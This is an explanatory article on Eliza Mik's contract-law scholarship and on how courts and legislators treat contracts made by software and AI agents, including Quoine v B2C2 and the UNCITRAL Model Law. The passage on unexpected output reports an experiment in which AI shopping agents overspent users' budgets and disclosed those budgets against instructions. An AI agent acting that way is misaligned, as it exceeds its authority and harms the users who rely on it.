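# Eliza Mik on Contract Law, Automated Agents and AI Legal Capacity

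## Eliza Mik's work and the contract rules behind it

Eliza Mik is a scholar of contract and technology law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Her central claim is that ordinary contract law already works for agreements people make through software, however sophisticated the software. A court decides whether such an agreement binds by looking at what the program showed the other party. It need not find that the program has a mind or treat it as a legal person. Mik writes in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts* (2025) that "what matters is the output of the computation - not the computation itself."

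A customer orders a £30 kettle from a company's website at three in the morning. The site takes the payment and sends an email headed "order accepted", but nobody at the company learns of the sale until the warehouse opens. Most people would say that the company has sold a kettle. Mik has spent nearly two decades studying why that is so, and whether the explanation still holds when a program does more than take orders.

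### From email to language models

Mik came to the subject from practice. According to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's profile page, *Prof. Eliza Mik*, she worked in-house for software and telecommunications companies in Australia, Poland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, advising on matters such as software licensing and digital signatures. Her University of Sydney doctorate, *Contract formation in open electronic networks* (2007), covers the topic of most of her later work. She taught at Singapore Management University from 2010 to 2018, spent 2019 at Melbourne Law School and joined the Chinese University of Hong Kong in January 2021, where she was still an assistant professor in 2026. She also belongs to an expert group on the digital economy at UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws for states to adopt. Her in-house experience shows in her writing,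 where she tends to begin with what a technology does and is impatient with lawyers who don't.

Her first articles dealt with electronic contracting. *The Effectiveness of Acceptances Communicated by Electronic Means* (2009) is about whether an old rule for posted letters governs email. In 2010 she published *Formation online*, a chapter in a treatise on contract formation, and an article on Australia's accession to a UN convention on electronic communications. The article also covers the use of automated systems in online deals.

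*The Unimportance of Being "Electronic"* (2011) is the fullest early statement of her position and contains the line "From a contract law perspective the Internet does not exist." Her argument is technical. The internet works in layers, with physical transmission at the bottom and the applications people use at the top, and "electronic" describes the impulses at the bottom. Lawyers do not sort contracts by whether the acceptance letter went by railway or by submarine, so they have no reason to keep a separate category of "electronic contracts." The email or web page conveys the meaning, and Mik thinks lawyers should look for differences that matter at that level. The article leaves out consumer protection law, which is a large omission for cases like the kettle customer's.

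Her second subject was smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and usually transfer digital assets when set conditions are met. *Smart contracts: Terminology, technical limitations and real world complexity* (2017) tests popular claims about them against technical and legal constraints. *Smart Contracts: Tales of Trust and Certainty* (2022) re-examines their technical attributes because she thought legal writers had taken too much for granted. In both papers, she doubts that code can deliver the certainty its promoters advertise.

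In 2020 she turned to artificial intelligence and contract formation. The subtitle of *From Automation to Autonomy* (2020), "Some Non-existent Problems in Contract Law", states its conclusion. *The Resilience of Contract Law in Light of Technological Change*, a chapter from the same year, uses smart contracts and autonomous agents to test how far the old principles extend. A 2021 chapter discusses legal personhood for AI, which she rejects. *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that the common law generally disregards how a party's statements are produced. The 2025 chapter quoted at the start restates the position against newer theories of machine intention.

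A failed prediction from these years is mild evidence against the idea that technology changes nothing. Earlier editions of the treatise that carried Mik's 2010 chapter had predicted that later ones would need no separate chapter on online contracts, because footnotes would be enough to cover the technology. In *Contracts Formed Online and 'by' Computers* (2023), her chapter for the third edition, Mik concedes that the prediction was largely wrong. She writes that the principles of formation were the same, but more commerce had moved online, and software had gone from conveying people's intentions to automating the whole process.

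Her latest subject is the large language model (LLM), an AI model trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. *Caveat Lector* (2024) is written for practising lawyers. It cautions them not to believe that systems like ChatGPT can understand and make legitimate legal arguments, according to Law360's report *Lawyers need to better understand perils of AI, paper argues*. *Contractual Deepfakes* (2026) examines whether LLMs can generate contracts and mostly concludes that they cannot. In November 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong announced her short commentary "AI Agents: Tools or …Actors?".

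### How a contract comes into being

Mik writes mainly about the common law, which judges in England built up case by case and which Australia, Singapore, Hong Kong and, with variations, the United States share. Lawyers in these places usually decide whether there is an agreement by looking for an offer and an acceptance. An offer is a proposal on definite terms that its maker is ready to be bound by as soon as the other side agrees. An acceptance is agreement to those terms. Each side must also give or promise something in return, which lawyers call consideration. For example, the buyer gives £30 and the seller gives a kettle.

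Courts tend to treat goods on display as an invitation to customers to make offers. On that view, the customer's click is the offer and the company's email is the acceptance. A differently worded site could itself make the offer, and the customer's click would then be an acceptance sent to an unattended server. The general rule is that an acceptance must reach the person who made the offer, but Mik points out that it need not reach that person's mind. Courts had held that delivery to a telex machine was sufficient even when nobody was attending it. The contract is therefore formed when the click reaches the server, even if the company's staff are not at work.

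Under an old exception, an acceptance sent by post takes effect when the sender posts it, even if the letter never arrives. Writers on e-commerce argued for years over whether email was "instantaneous" enough to fall outside the exception. Mik thinks speed is the wrong test, because an email can arrive quickly and still be caught by a spam filter. She goes back to *Brinkibon*, a 1982 House of Lords decision about telex, in which Lord Wilberforce referred to the parties' intentions, sound business practice and "a judgment where the risks should lie".

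Mik's 2011 article shows that both rules allocate risk awkwardly. If an emailed acceptance binds on sending and then gets lost, the person who made the offer has a contract without knowing it. If it binds only on arrival, the sender cannot safely start work without a confirmation, and the postal exception existed to spare people a circle of confirmations. Rather than apply a formula, Mik would have courts ask how far the exchange resembled a face-to-face conversation, who chose the method of communication and who chose to leave a message unread. Her version of technological neutrality therefore still requires lawyers to know a good deal about how mail servers work.

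A contract requires an intention to create legal relations as well as offer and acceptance. Two friends who agree to have dinner have exchanged an offer and an acceptance, but neither expects the agreement to be enforced in court. Courts normally presume this intention in business dealings but not between friends. Ooi (2019), a lecturer at Singapore Management University, describes the requirement as an agreement in which each party shows "an objective intention to be legally bound", and sees a "contracting problem" when software enters into contracts with no human input.

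Under the objective theory of contract, a court judges the parties by what their words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, not by their private thoughts. A seller who says "done" is bound even if he silently hopes that the buyer will walk away. In the kettle example, a reasonable customer would read "order accepted" in the email as the company's agreement to sell, whatever anyone at the company was thinking at the time. Mik combines this with a second principle, that people can express intention in any manner, by a click as well as by a signature. In *Much ado about artificial intelligence* she adds a practical reason, which is that commerce would become very uncertain if a business could disown what its customers see on their screens by calling it "the product of mindless computer operations".

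The same theory can be hard on the customer. A person who signs a document is bound by it, even if they haven't read it. Without a signature, terms become part of the contract if the business gave reasonable notice of them, and particularly onerous terms need more notice. The kettle buyer who never opened the link marked "terms and conditions" may therefore have agreed to all of them. Mik points out, in reply to those who blame the internet for this, that standard forms bound people who had not read them long before websites existed.

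Mik finds one real technical difficulty. The objective theory assumes that a statement looks the same to the person who makes it and the person who receives it, but a web page may look different to each. Browsers can arrange the same page differently or, in extreme cases, omit part of it, and a customer may reach the order page without seeing the notice on the home page. In such cases neither side has behaved unreasonably, and it is unclear what the company "said".

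There is also a deeper disagreement about the theory's purpose. In *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, Toomey accepts that common-law teachers have presented it as settled law for a century, but treats it as a rule of evidence. On this reading, what people mean still matters, and courts look at outward conduct because it is the best available proof of that meaning. Both readings probably give the same result for the kettle sale, because people set up the site intending to sell kettles at the listed price. They give different results when software settles on a bargain that no human had in mind.

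### Persons, capacity and agents

Only legal persons can be parties to an agreement. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, defines legal personhood as an entity's capacity to bear rights and duties within a legal system. Human beings and companies both have it. *Property/Personhood and AI* (2024) describes conferring personhood as a choice that legal systems make, so no feature of a company or a computer determines by itself whether it is a legal person.

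Legal capacity is narrower than legal personality. It is the legally recognised ability to enter into binding transactions such as contracts. A nine-year-old is a legal person with many rights but has only a limited capacity to contract. If the kettle customer were nine, the company might have trouble enforcing the sale, whether or not it was made through a website. Under present law, the server and the program on it are things the company owns or rents, not legal persons.

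Agency explains how one person can make a contract for another. Suppose the company kept a shop open all night with an assistant at the till. If the assistant sold a kettle, the company would be the seller, because an agent who acts within the authority given by a principal binds the principal. Apparent authority is also enough, so if the company had privately told the assistant to sell nothing after midnight, a customer who had no way of knowing this could still hold the company to the sale.

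Calling software an "agent" does not give it any authority in law or make it anyone's agent in the sense that the night-shift assistant is. But the word can make a website seem like the assistant in another form. A member of the working group behind Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act recalls, on a University of Ottawa page, that the group settled on the term "electronic agent" and then argued over whether such agents were mere instruments or something more. Today's term "AI agent", meaning software that pursues a task through many steps on a user's behalf, can cause the same confusion. A court can take the more direct route of attribution, treating the site's output as the company's own act.

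### Three questions that people run together

In the kettle sale, the rules on offer, acceptance and intention decide whether there is a contract, and the rules on personhood, capacity, agency and attribution decide whom it binds. Neither set of rules helps much in judging whether the contract is a good one.

Much of the writing that Mik criticizes confuses one of these with another. In *Artificial intention, unintended contracts* she describes a recurring theory that contracts made through programs are invalid because programs have no mental states, and a rival theory that upholds the contracts by attributing an "artificial" intention or even personhood to the programs. The rival theory responds to a doubt about whether a contract exists by proposing a new possible party to it. If the objective theory already makes the 3 a.m. email an acceptance, that doubt doesn't arise and there is no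 need to propose another party.

*Contractual Deepfakes* is about the quality of contracts. Mik separates the agreement, which creates the parties' rights and duties, from the document that records it. Either can exist without the other, since most kettle sales have no negotiated document and an unused template records nobody's agreement. She defines a "viable contract" as a contractual document that suits the parties' transaction and complies with the applicable law. Enforceability is only the minimum. Suppose the company had asked a chatbot to write its terms of sale, and the plausible legal prose it received included a clause requiring the customer to return the kettle when the lease ends. If the customer clicks "I agree", there may well be a contract that binds them both, but it is a bad one because lease terms don't belong in a sale.

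The distinction also explains why Mik treats computation differently in 2025 and 2026. Her 2025 statement that the computation does not matter is about formation, where a court can ignore how the text came about. In 2026 she spent several pages on how language models compute, including the probability of the next word. There she was discussing drafting, and she thinks the way a model produces text is a reason to distrust the result. She accepts in the same paper that under the objective theory it makes no difference whether a person typed the words or a computer generated them, so a company that adopts a machine-written document it has not read can expect a court to hold it to the words.

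## Deciding whether a contract made by software is binding

Nobody doubts that a vending machine's sales are valid, even though its owner is usually absent and never meets the buyers. Mik used this example in her 2017 article on smart contracts to correct technologists who thought the machine was itself a contract. She wrote that in law the machine is an offer to the world at large. The owner makes the offer by displaying the goods, and anyone who selects an item and puts in the money forms a contract with the owner.

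Her authority was *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, an English case from 1971. Mr Thornton drove up to an automatic car park, took a ticket from the machine at the entrance and was later injured there. The company relied on a notice inside the building that excluded its liability. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of such a machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to receive money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in. The contract already exists by the time the ticket comes out, so the ticket can't add conditions to it. The contract was formed even though nobody at the company knew that Mr Thornton had arrived.

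The same reasoning applies to software. A driver judges the car park's offer by what the machine displays, whether gears or a computer produce the display. In *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, Mik calls the common law of contract "technology neutral" for this reason, and argues that lawyers should start with the law rather than with "overdramatized descriptions of technology". She goes further in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts*, arguing that the law is generally unconcerned with how complex the parties' programs are. She attributes the contrary theories to muddled technical terms, disregard of long-standing commercial practice and a misunderstanding of the role of mental states in contract formation. She limits her claim to the common law and qualifies it with "generally" and "in principle".

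The vending machine is an easy case because its owner chose both the goods and the price. A program that calculates prices may set terms that no human has seen and that its owner may not want.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

This happened in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. Quoine also traded on its own exchange to keep the market active. Its "Quoter Program" took prices from other exchanges and placed buy and sell orders. Quoine's technical chief estimated that the company made about 98% of such market-making trades.

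On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the Quoter Program, which lost its access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the orders to exchange ether (ETH) for bitcoin (BTC) dwindled. Using the few that remained, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.

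B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that there might be too few orders, so he had given it a fallback or "deep" price of 10 BTC for 1 ETH. The going rate was about 0.04 BTC. On 19 April the fallback took effect, and the customers' forced orders were matched with B2C2's offers at 10 and 9.99999 BTC. B2C2 sold about 309 ETH in thirteen trades for about 3,092 BTC, compared with roughly 12 BTC at the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

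The judges readily found that contracts existed. They relied on *Thornton* and on a 2007 English case about insurance software, in which the insurers had set criteria in advance and the program issued policies without consulting them further. The English judge had held that a policy could bind an insurer that was temporarily unaware of it. By the same reasoning, the Singapore Court of Appeal held that a contract arose when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, even though neither side knew there would be a trade or on what terms.

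Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void at common law if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted, and at what time.

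The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour could be traced back to Boonen's decisions. The majority considered what he knew from the programming up to the moment of the contract, so that the test would also cover a trader who learns of a mistake later and leaves the program running to profit from it. They asked whether Boonen knew or should have known, when he set the deep price, that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that.

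The trial judge had found that he was not. Boonen wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in freak conditions, and he had lowered the price from "a very high number" to 50 BTC and then to 10. The majority thought he could have known of the mistake only if he had foreseen "a perfect storm of events". They also held that the customers had made no mistake about a term. Both sides' programs had worked as written, and the customers' error was to assume that the exchange would not fail.

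Lord Mance dissented. He agreed that this was not a mistake about a term, but he would have set the trades aside in equity. His test was whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that only a fundamental error could explain the trades. Boonen did see this, and at 6.15 the next morning he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email little weight because it showed what he thought after the trades, whereas Lord Mance treated it as the key document. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords" and that people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction. The majority replied, in effect, that these traders had come close to accepting such results, because they had chosen to deal through algorithms without reserving a right to review the results, and that a court should not give them "another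 last look".

### What Mik made of the case

Between the trial and the appeal, Mik (2019) discussed the case in *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess*, written with Kelvin Low of the City University of Hong Kong. They agreed, citing *Thornton*, that a party can make a contract without being aware of it, but thought the trial judge had gone badly wrong on mistake. He had looked only at what Boonen knew when writing the program, and they argued that a programmer can't know of a future mistake. They also accused the judge of confusing knowledge with motive, which they said turned the law of mistake into a weak version of the law of deceit.

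Their best example came from an earlier Singapore case, in which a seller's website offered a laser printer for S$66 instead of S$3,854 and buyers ordered hundreds. Because the buyers were human, the court could ask what they knew. If a human seller made the same mistake and a buyer's program placed the orders, the trial judge's rule would almost always protect the buyer. Low and Mik preferred a test based on what the parties would have known if they had made the deal in person, which Quoine had proposed and the judge had rejected as "wholly artificial".

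The Singapore Court of Appeal quoted this criticism and answered part of it. It said that a programmer need only have in mind the type of mistake, not the particular one, and that knowledge gained later also counts. This answers the objection that programmers would have to predict the particular mistake. It is a weaker answer to the objection about motive, because the majority still asked whether the programmer meant to exploit the mistake. Lord Mance pointed out that, at common law, it can be enough that a party knows of the mistake and says nothing. The majority's test also gives an awkward result in the printer example. The human seller would probably get relief if the buyer's programmer had built the software to look for pricing errors, but probably not if the software simply bought printers whenever they were cheap.

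*Quoine* therefore supports Mik on whether a contract exists, but the majority rejected her view of when a mistake should undo it. The majority's test also depends on the software being deterministic. It is hard to see how a judge would apply it to a language model, whose developers never chose the price or wrote a rule for setting it. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for programs that might be said to have minds of their own. Under the test that Low and Mik preferred, or Lord Mance's similar one, a court could ask what a reasonable trader would have realised, without examining how the program works. On this point, Mik's approach is more technologically neutral than the majority's.

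### Output the user did not expect

Legislators have tried to deal with such surprises. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) without a vote in December 2024. The Model Law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Under the text that UNCITRAL agreed, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the system's action counts as that of the person who uses it for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

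Up to this point the Model Law closely matches Mik's position. Article 8, which countries may choose not to adopt, makes an exception for unexpected actions by the software. The other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree to exclude this rule.

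The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a case that would fit Article 8. A man in the United States persuaded a General Motors dealer's chatbot to accept his offer of one dollar for a new car. The dealer could not reasonably have expected the chatbot to accept, and the customer must have known that. Existing law can handle extreme cases like this one fairly easily. A court applying the objective theory would probably reach the same result without Article 8, because no reasonable customer would believe that the dealer meant to sell a car for a dollar.

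Smaller errors are harder to resolve. Gilbert + Tobin also describe an experiment in which AI agents shopped for a mobile phone. About 10% of the time the agents paid substantially more than the user's maximum, and the figure rose towards 20% with a mid-range budget. A shop that receives an ordinary order at an ordinary price has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the buyer would have to pay under both the objective theory and Article 8. However, the agents also routinely disclosed their users' budgets, against instructions, and a shop that knows the limit is in a weaker position if it accepts an order above it. If the shop was also using a program, the difficulty in *Quoine* arises again, because Article 8 does not specify whose knowledge counts or when.

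Gilbert + Tobin object that "reasonableness" is an uncertain standard for systems from which one should expect the unexpected. This could undermine the exception altogether, because if users should expect a language model to do almost anything, there is hardly any action they "could not reasonably have expected".

The firm also sets out a disagreement about whether the user has agreed to anything. Lauren Scholz argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise. Oliver treats setting up the program as an open offer to deal on whatever terms it proposes. This view extends *Thornton* a long way and needs a limit, since few people would read a car dealer's chatbot as an offer to sell at any price. Under Scholz's view, a shop could lose a sale because the user's instructions were vague, even though it usually can't see them, which is what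 the objective theory is meant to prevent.

Officials are less sure than Mik that the existing rules are enough. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the European Commission was considering ways to reduce legal uncertainty about automated contracts, including adoption of the Model Law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the status of contracts formed between AI agents as unsettled and dependent on the governing law. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a joint project with UNCITRAL, offers terms that businesses could agree on before they let their systems trade. Mik would have little reason to object to this solution, since it uses an ordinary contract to settle in advance what the programs' output will mean.

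### Whether anyone has to mean it

Toomey attacks the objective theory itself. In *Agentic...Zombies?*, Hoffman, a contracts scholar who largely shares Toomey's view of the theory, summarises the argument. One language model writes that it can supply 1,000 widgets for $1,000, and another replies "You got a deal!" A reasonable observer would see an agreement, so if only outward signs count, the state must enforce it. Toomey thinks this is absurd.

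He has two reasons. First, words may mean nothing unless somebody intends to communicate, as when clouds happen to spell out a sentence. Second, the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's autonomy and protecting those who rely on a promise, concern beings with minds. He therefore treats the objective theory as a rule of evidence, under which courts ignore a seller who later claims to have been joking because they don't trust the claim.

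Toomey's example of two models is a stronger objection to the textbook version of the theory than to Mik's account. Her contracts have people or companies on both sides, and the output counts because it is the statement one party has presented to the other. Toomey's models act for nobody, so there are no parties to bind. He also accepts that two humans can agree to be bound by what a model produces, which is close to how the majority in *Quoine* saw the traders.

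Hoffman objects that many real disputes will fall between these cases. A company might give a purchasing agent broad authority and then find that, because of a configuration error, the agent completed 12,000 transactions over the weekend, all with a clause requiring the company to cover certain losses of the supplier. The company authorised the agent but never considered the clause, and its staff have begun accepting the goods. Hoffman sees good reasons to enforce such deals even though no one meant them. Suppliers have shipped goods in reliance on them, and courts could not cheaply investigate the intentions behind each one. Companies would also deploy agents more aggressively if they could avoid liability by blaming the agent.

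American legislatures have already adopted a similar rule. Hoffman cites a uniform statute, adopted in 49 states, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Mik wants the same result, but the statute achieves it through legislation, and the comment refers to intention, which her own argument does not need.

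Hoffman is more persuasive about the cases that courts will actually see, but his reasons depend on the facts. If courts should enforce an unintended bargain because the other side relied on it, the case for enforcement is weak where that side notices the error the next morning and has lost nothing by it. Lord Mance saw B2C2's position this way. A lawyer can therefore accept Hoffman's answer to Toomey and still think that *Quoine* was wrongly decided.

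Even when a contract exists, a court may have to decide what it means. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), courts interpret contracts with methods that presuppose a human whose intentions can be found. Agency law can bind a company to a deal, but it doesn't help a judge determine what the company meant by a clause that nobody there wrote or read. The paper suggests that the instructions given to the model may become the evidence of the company's intentions. The objective theory offers a partial answer, because courts already hold people to standard terms they have not read and give the words their reasonable meaning. It will help less when the words are ambiguous and the only negotiations were between two models.

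Other scholars have reached conclusions similar to Mik's. Herbosch (2023), in *Contracting with Artificial Intelligence*, compared the requirement of intent in several legal systems and found that courts often apply it loosely. He argues that the requirement appears to conflict with AI because lawyers state it too generally, and concludes that it does not prevent people from contracting through systems whose deals they did not foresee. Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, finds that no special regime is needed for the legal status of such systems, the validity of their contracts or the treatment of unexpected outputs. The agreement among these scholars is impressive on validity but less so on unexpected outputs, since the judges in *Quoine* disagreed about a program far simpler than a language model.

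### When the weak intention is the customer's

Mik is much more worried about what technology does to human choices. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's list of her work includes a 2015 talk on the "erosion of contractual intention" in online consumer transactions, subtitled "Is there a legal problem yet?" She went on to write articles and chapters on the erosion of consumers' autonomy, persuasive technologies and consent in a world of smart objects. A 2024 chapter is titled "The Algorithmic Exploitation of Consumers".

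This concern is connected to Mik's view that a contract can bind a company that knew nothing about it. The objective theory judges agreement by outward signs, so a company can't escape a sale by arguing that its software had no intentions, nor can a customer easily escape one by arguing that the software undermined theirs. Suppose the kettle company's website detects that a customer buys impulsively at three in the morning, and holds back its most tempting offer until then. The customer's click looks the same as one made after a week's thought, and a court applying the objective theory will treat it the same way.

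The law has rules for defective consent, but they don't fit this case well. Misrepresentation requires a false statement, and the offer may be true. Duress requires illegitimate pressure, and undue influence usually arises from a relationship of trust or dependence, which few customers have with a shop. A customer who wants to undo the purchase would probably do better by relying on consumer protection law, such as a statutory right to cancel, than by arguing that there was never a contract.

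## Deciding who is bound when software makes the contract

The judges in *Quoine* treated the people and companies behind the trading programs as the parties to the trades. Few lawyers would object to that approach when a program follows rules its owner wrote. But an AI agent that picks the goods, the seller and the price resembles an employee more than a vending machine, and lawyers disagree about how much that resemblance should matter legally.

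Mik regards the software as a tool whose output binds whoever uses it. Other writers would borrow from agency law, so that the software could bind its user only when acting within its authority. A few would let the software itself, or a company it runs, be the party to the contract. The choice matters mainly when the software does something its user didn't want, such as overspending, because it affects who bears the loss.

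### Software as a tool

Mik's 2020 article, *From Automation to Autonomy*, attributes a program's output to its operator, as distinct from its user, according to an outline in Tech & Law Digest's *When AI Signs the Contract* (2026). In the kettle sale, the company operates the website and the customer only uses it, so the confirmation email is the company's statement. Mik rejects theories that treat the program as separate from its operator, as an agent or as having human qualities.

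Under this approach, the software does not need understanding, property or legal status. It is enough that somebody put it to work and the other party received its output as that person's statement. Mik is careful about the preposition too, and in the title of her 2023 chapter she puts quotation marks around "by" when referring to contracts formed "by" computers.

Kerr (1999), though a critic of the rule, makes the best practical argument for it in *Spirits in a Material World*. Kerr compares using such software to signing a contract without reading it. The signature binds because other people reasonably rely on it, whatever the signer intended. Holding users to what their software agrees to also puts the risk on the people best able to control it, and gives them a reason to program the software properly and monitor it. Kerr admits that reliance is a weaker reason when the other side is also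 a machine and no human knew of the deal. Hoffman reads the American statutes on electronic agents as adopting the rule anyway.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page of the website said the opposite, and the airline refused his claim. The tribunal took the airline's argument to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

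The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", which is similar to Mik's own reasoning. The newsletter TinyFish rightly warns that the holding is narrow, since the claim concerned careless advice, not contract formation. The case is evidence only against the defence that the software alone was responsible. It does not favour the tool approach over the agency approach, because an airline would also be liable for bad advice from a human at its check-in desk.

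Critics usually complain that the tool approach is too harsh. Ooi (2018), in *Contracts Formed by Software*, objects that it binds users to any malfunction. Kerr makes a more technical objection, using the example of a factory whose purchasing software has to weigh dwindling supplies against warehouse costs and a preference for certain suppliers. The software makes an offer that follows logically from its priorities but that nobody at the factory wanted, and a supplier who knows this accepts it. Kerr argues that if the law treats the offer as the factory's own, the factory has made no mistake, so the rules that relieve mistaken parties cannot help it.

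Mik answers that attribution leaves the ordinary defences in place, so an operator can still rely on an apparent mistake, or on a lack of contractual intention that the other side could see. Ooi takes a similar position, proposing that software's statements should bind its user unless the other party knows of the mistake. Still, *Quoine* partly supports Kerr, since the majority found no mistake about a term where the programs had worked as written. An AI agent that ignores a clear instruction should be an easier case, since it has not worked as its user intended.

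Drafters could have given users wider defences in the statutes. TinyFish describes a 1999 memorandum to the drafters of the American uniform law that proposed treating the software's operations as the user's acts, with exceptions for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The last exception could excuse users from almost anything a language model does.

Mik's word "operator" is also ambiguous when the AI agent is an online service, because the customer sets the task but another company runs the model and decides what it can do. On Mik's premises, the buyer is presumably the person in whose name the agent places the order, not the service provider, just as a telephone company doesn't buy what its subscribers order by phone. The buyer would have to recover any loss from the provider under the provider's own terms of service.

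### Borrowing from the law of agency

Kerr thought lawmakers had wrongly assumed that they must either treat software as a person or treat everything it does as its user's act. His model for a middle position was Roman slavery. Roman law did not recognise slaves as persons, yet they ran much of Rome's commerce and could make contracts for their masters. A slave's contract bound the other party, but it bound the master only if he had authorised it. A master could therefore send a slave out to bargain, approve nothing in advance, and enforce only the deals he liked. Kerr gives this as an example of the kind of rule to avoid.

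Modern agency law is more balanced, and it does not require an agent to have the capacity to make the contract personally. A child can buy something for an adult that the child could not validly buy alone, because the intention that counts is the adult's. Kerr infers that software could fill the same role, although this would require legislation, since agency law applies only to legal persons. He would apply only the rules that govern dealings between the user and the outside party, because software cannot owe its user the duties of loyalty and care that a human agent owes.

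Authority would then limit the user's liability. Software would have actual authority for the operations its user had consented to, and could have apparent authority for others, like the night-shift assistant in the kettle shop. The user would not be liable for a deal outside both, but could ratify it by approving it afterwards. Under the ordinary rules, a principal can ratify a deal only if the other party knew an agent was acting for somebody. Kerr liked this restriction because it would encourage people to disclose that they were dealing through a machine.

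The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White also favour treating programs as agents in law. On their view, a company would be treated as knowing the information its program acquires in a transaction, as it is with a human employee. This would help with the problem that divided the judges in *Quoine*. If a shop's software received a message stating a customer's budget, the shop would count as knowing the budget, and the court would not need to ask what a programmer had in mind months earlier. The approach would help less when a program receives the relevant data but cannot recognise a mistake in it.

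Kerr wanted agency to release users from some deals, whereas Scholz (2018) wants it to provide a firmer basis for enforcing them. *Algorithmic Contracts* distinguishes algorithms that are mere tools from those that are artificial agents, according to how predictable and complex their decisions are. Ordinary contract law is adequate for most of them. The exceptions are "black box" agents, which choose the terms by a logic people can't follow. Scholz finds only a tenuous case for enforcing their contracts under accepted doctrine, and proposes treating them as constructive agents. A court would then apply agency principles to the software without deciding that it is an agent.

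In her 2020 article, Mik lists agency among the theories that fail. One reason, according to Ooi, is that the approach ascribes unrealistic characteristics to software. In her 2011 article, Mik warned that a separate category for electronic contracts "would justify the creation of idiosyncratic principles". Her reasoning also supports an objection to Scholz's constructive agency, under which a judge would have to decide when software had become too opaque to count as a tool, even though the other party sees the same order on the screen either way.

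This is a good argument against Scholz's dividing line, but a weaker one against Kerr, whose approach depends on what the user authorised. In practice, Kerr's approach and Mik's will often lead to the same result, because apparent authority and the objective theory both depend on how things looked to the other side. But Mik would hold the buyer to the order unless the seller knew, or perhaps should have known, that something was wrong, whereas agency law requires the seller to point to something the buyer did that made the software look authorised. Mik's rule is therefore better for sellers and worse for people who let AI agents act for them online.

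### Software as a legal person

Lawmakers could make software a legal person. To be useful to the other party to a contract, the software would need property from which to pay its debts. It would also need a stable identity, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) imagines FBI investigators trying to trace an incident through interconnected AI systems. Some of the agents run on one company's model and some on another's, and they may be one actor or eighteen. Some also relied on a crowd-sourced mapping service that only relays its users' data. A "thin" identity would connect each action to a human principal, while a "thick" one would identify AI agents as lasting entities with their own goals, so that the law could give them incentives directly. The paper proposes a new kind of company for both purposes, the algorithmic corporation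 or "A-corp", which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes as owned by humans and run by AIs.

The identity problem is awkward for Mik's theory because a court can't attribute output to an operator it can't find. The problem is less serious in contract than in accidents or crime, since a seller normally deals with a named customer and can refuse an order from an unidentified buyer. The A-corp also fits her theory better than it first appears to. The company would be the legal person, as now, and a court could treat the AI's output as the company's statement, as it does with a website's. The new elements would be who manages the company and whose money backs it.

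*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that AI agents will become "consumers of law". An agent doing market research for a startup might buy data under a contract and sue for a refund if the data never arrived. Agents will therefore have uses for contracts, but the startup could be both the buyer and the claimant. The agent's legal personhood becomes important only if it is trading on its own account.

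Linarelli, in *Artificial Intelligence and Contract Formation*, asks what an AI would need in order to be a contracting party in a philosophical or psychological sense. It would have to act on real intentions that humans could recognise, and be able to share an intention with the humans it dealt with. Linarelli considers today's language models "talkers, not doers" but expects later systems to have more robust agency. On Mik's premises, however, real intentions in the software would not change whose statement the other party received. A secretary has intentions too, but the letter the secretary types is still the employer's offer. This reply works as long as the AI is acting for somebody. If it were bargaining for itself, Linarelli's conditions would be a sensible place to start.

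Mik's case against personhood is therefore limited to what contract law needs. She took up the subject in a 2021 chapter, "AI as a Legal Entity", and returned to it in 2025, when she rejected personhood as a way to save contracts whose validity had never been in doubt. Her argument leaves open whether software could qualify for legal personality, and whether a legislature might have other reasons to confer it, such as compensating accident victims.

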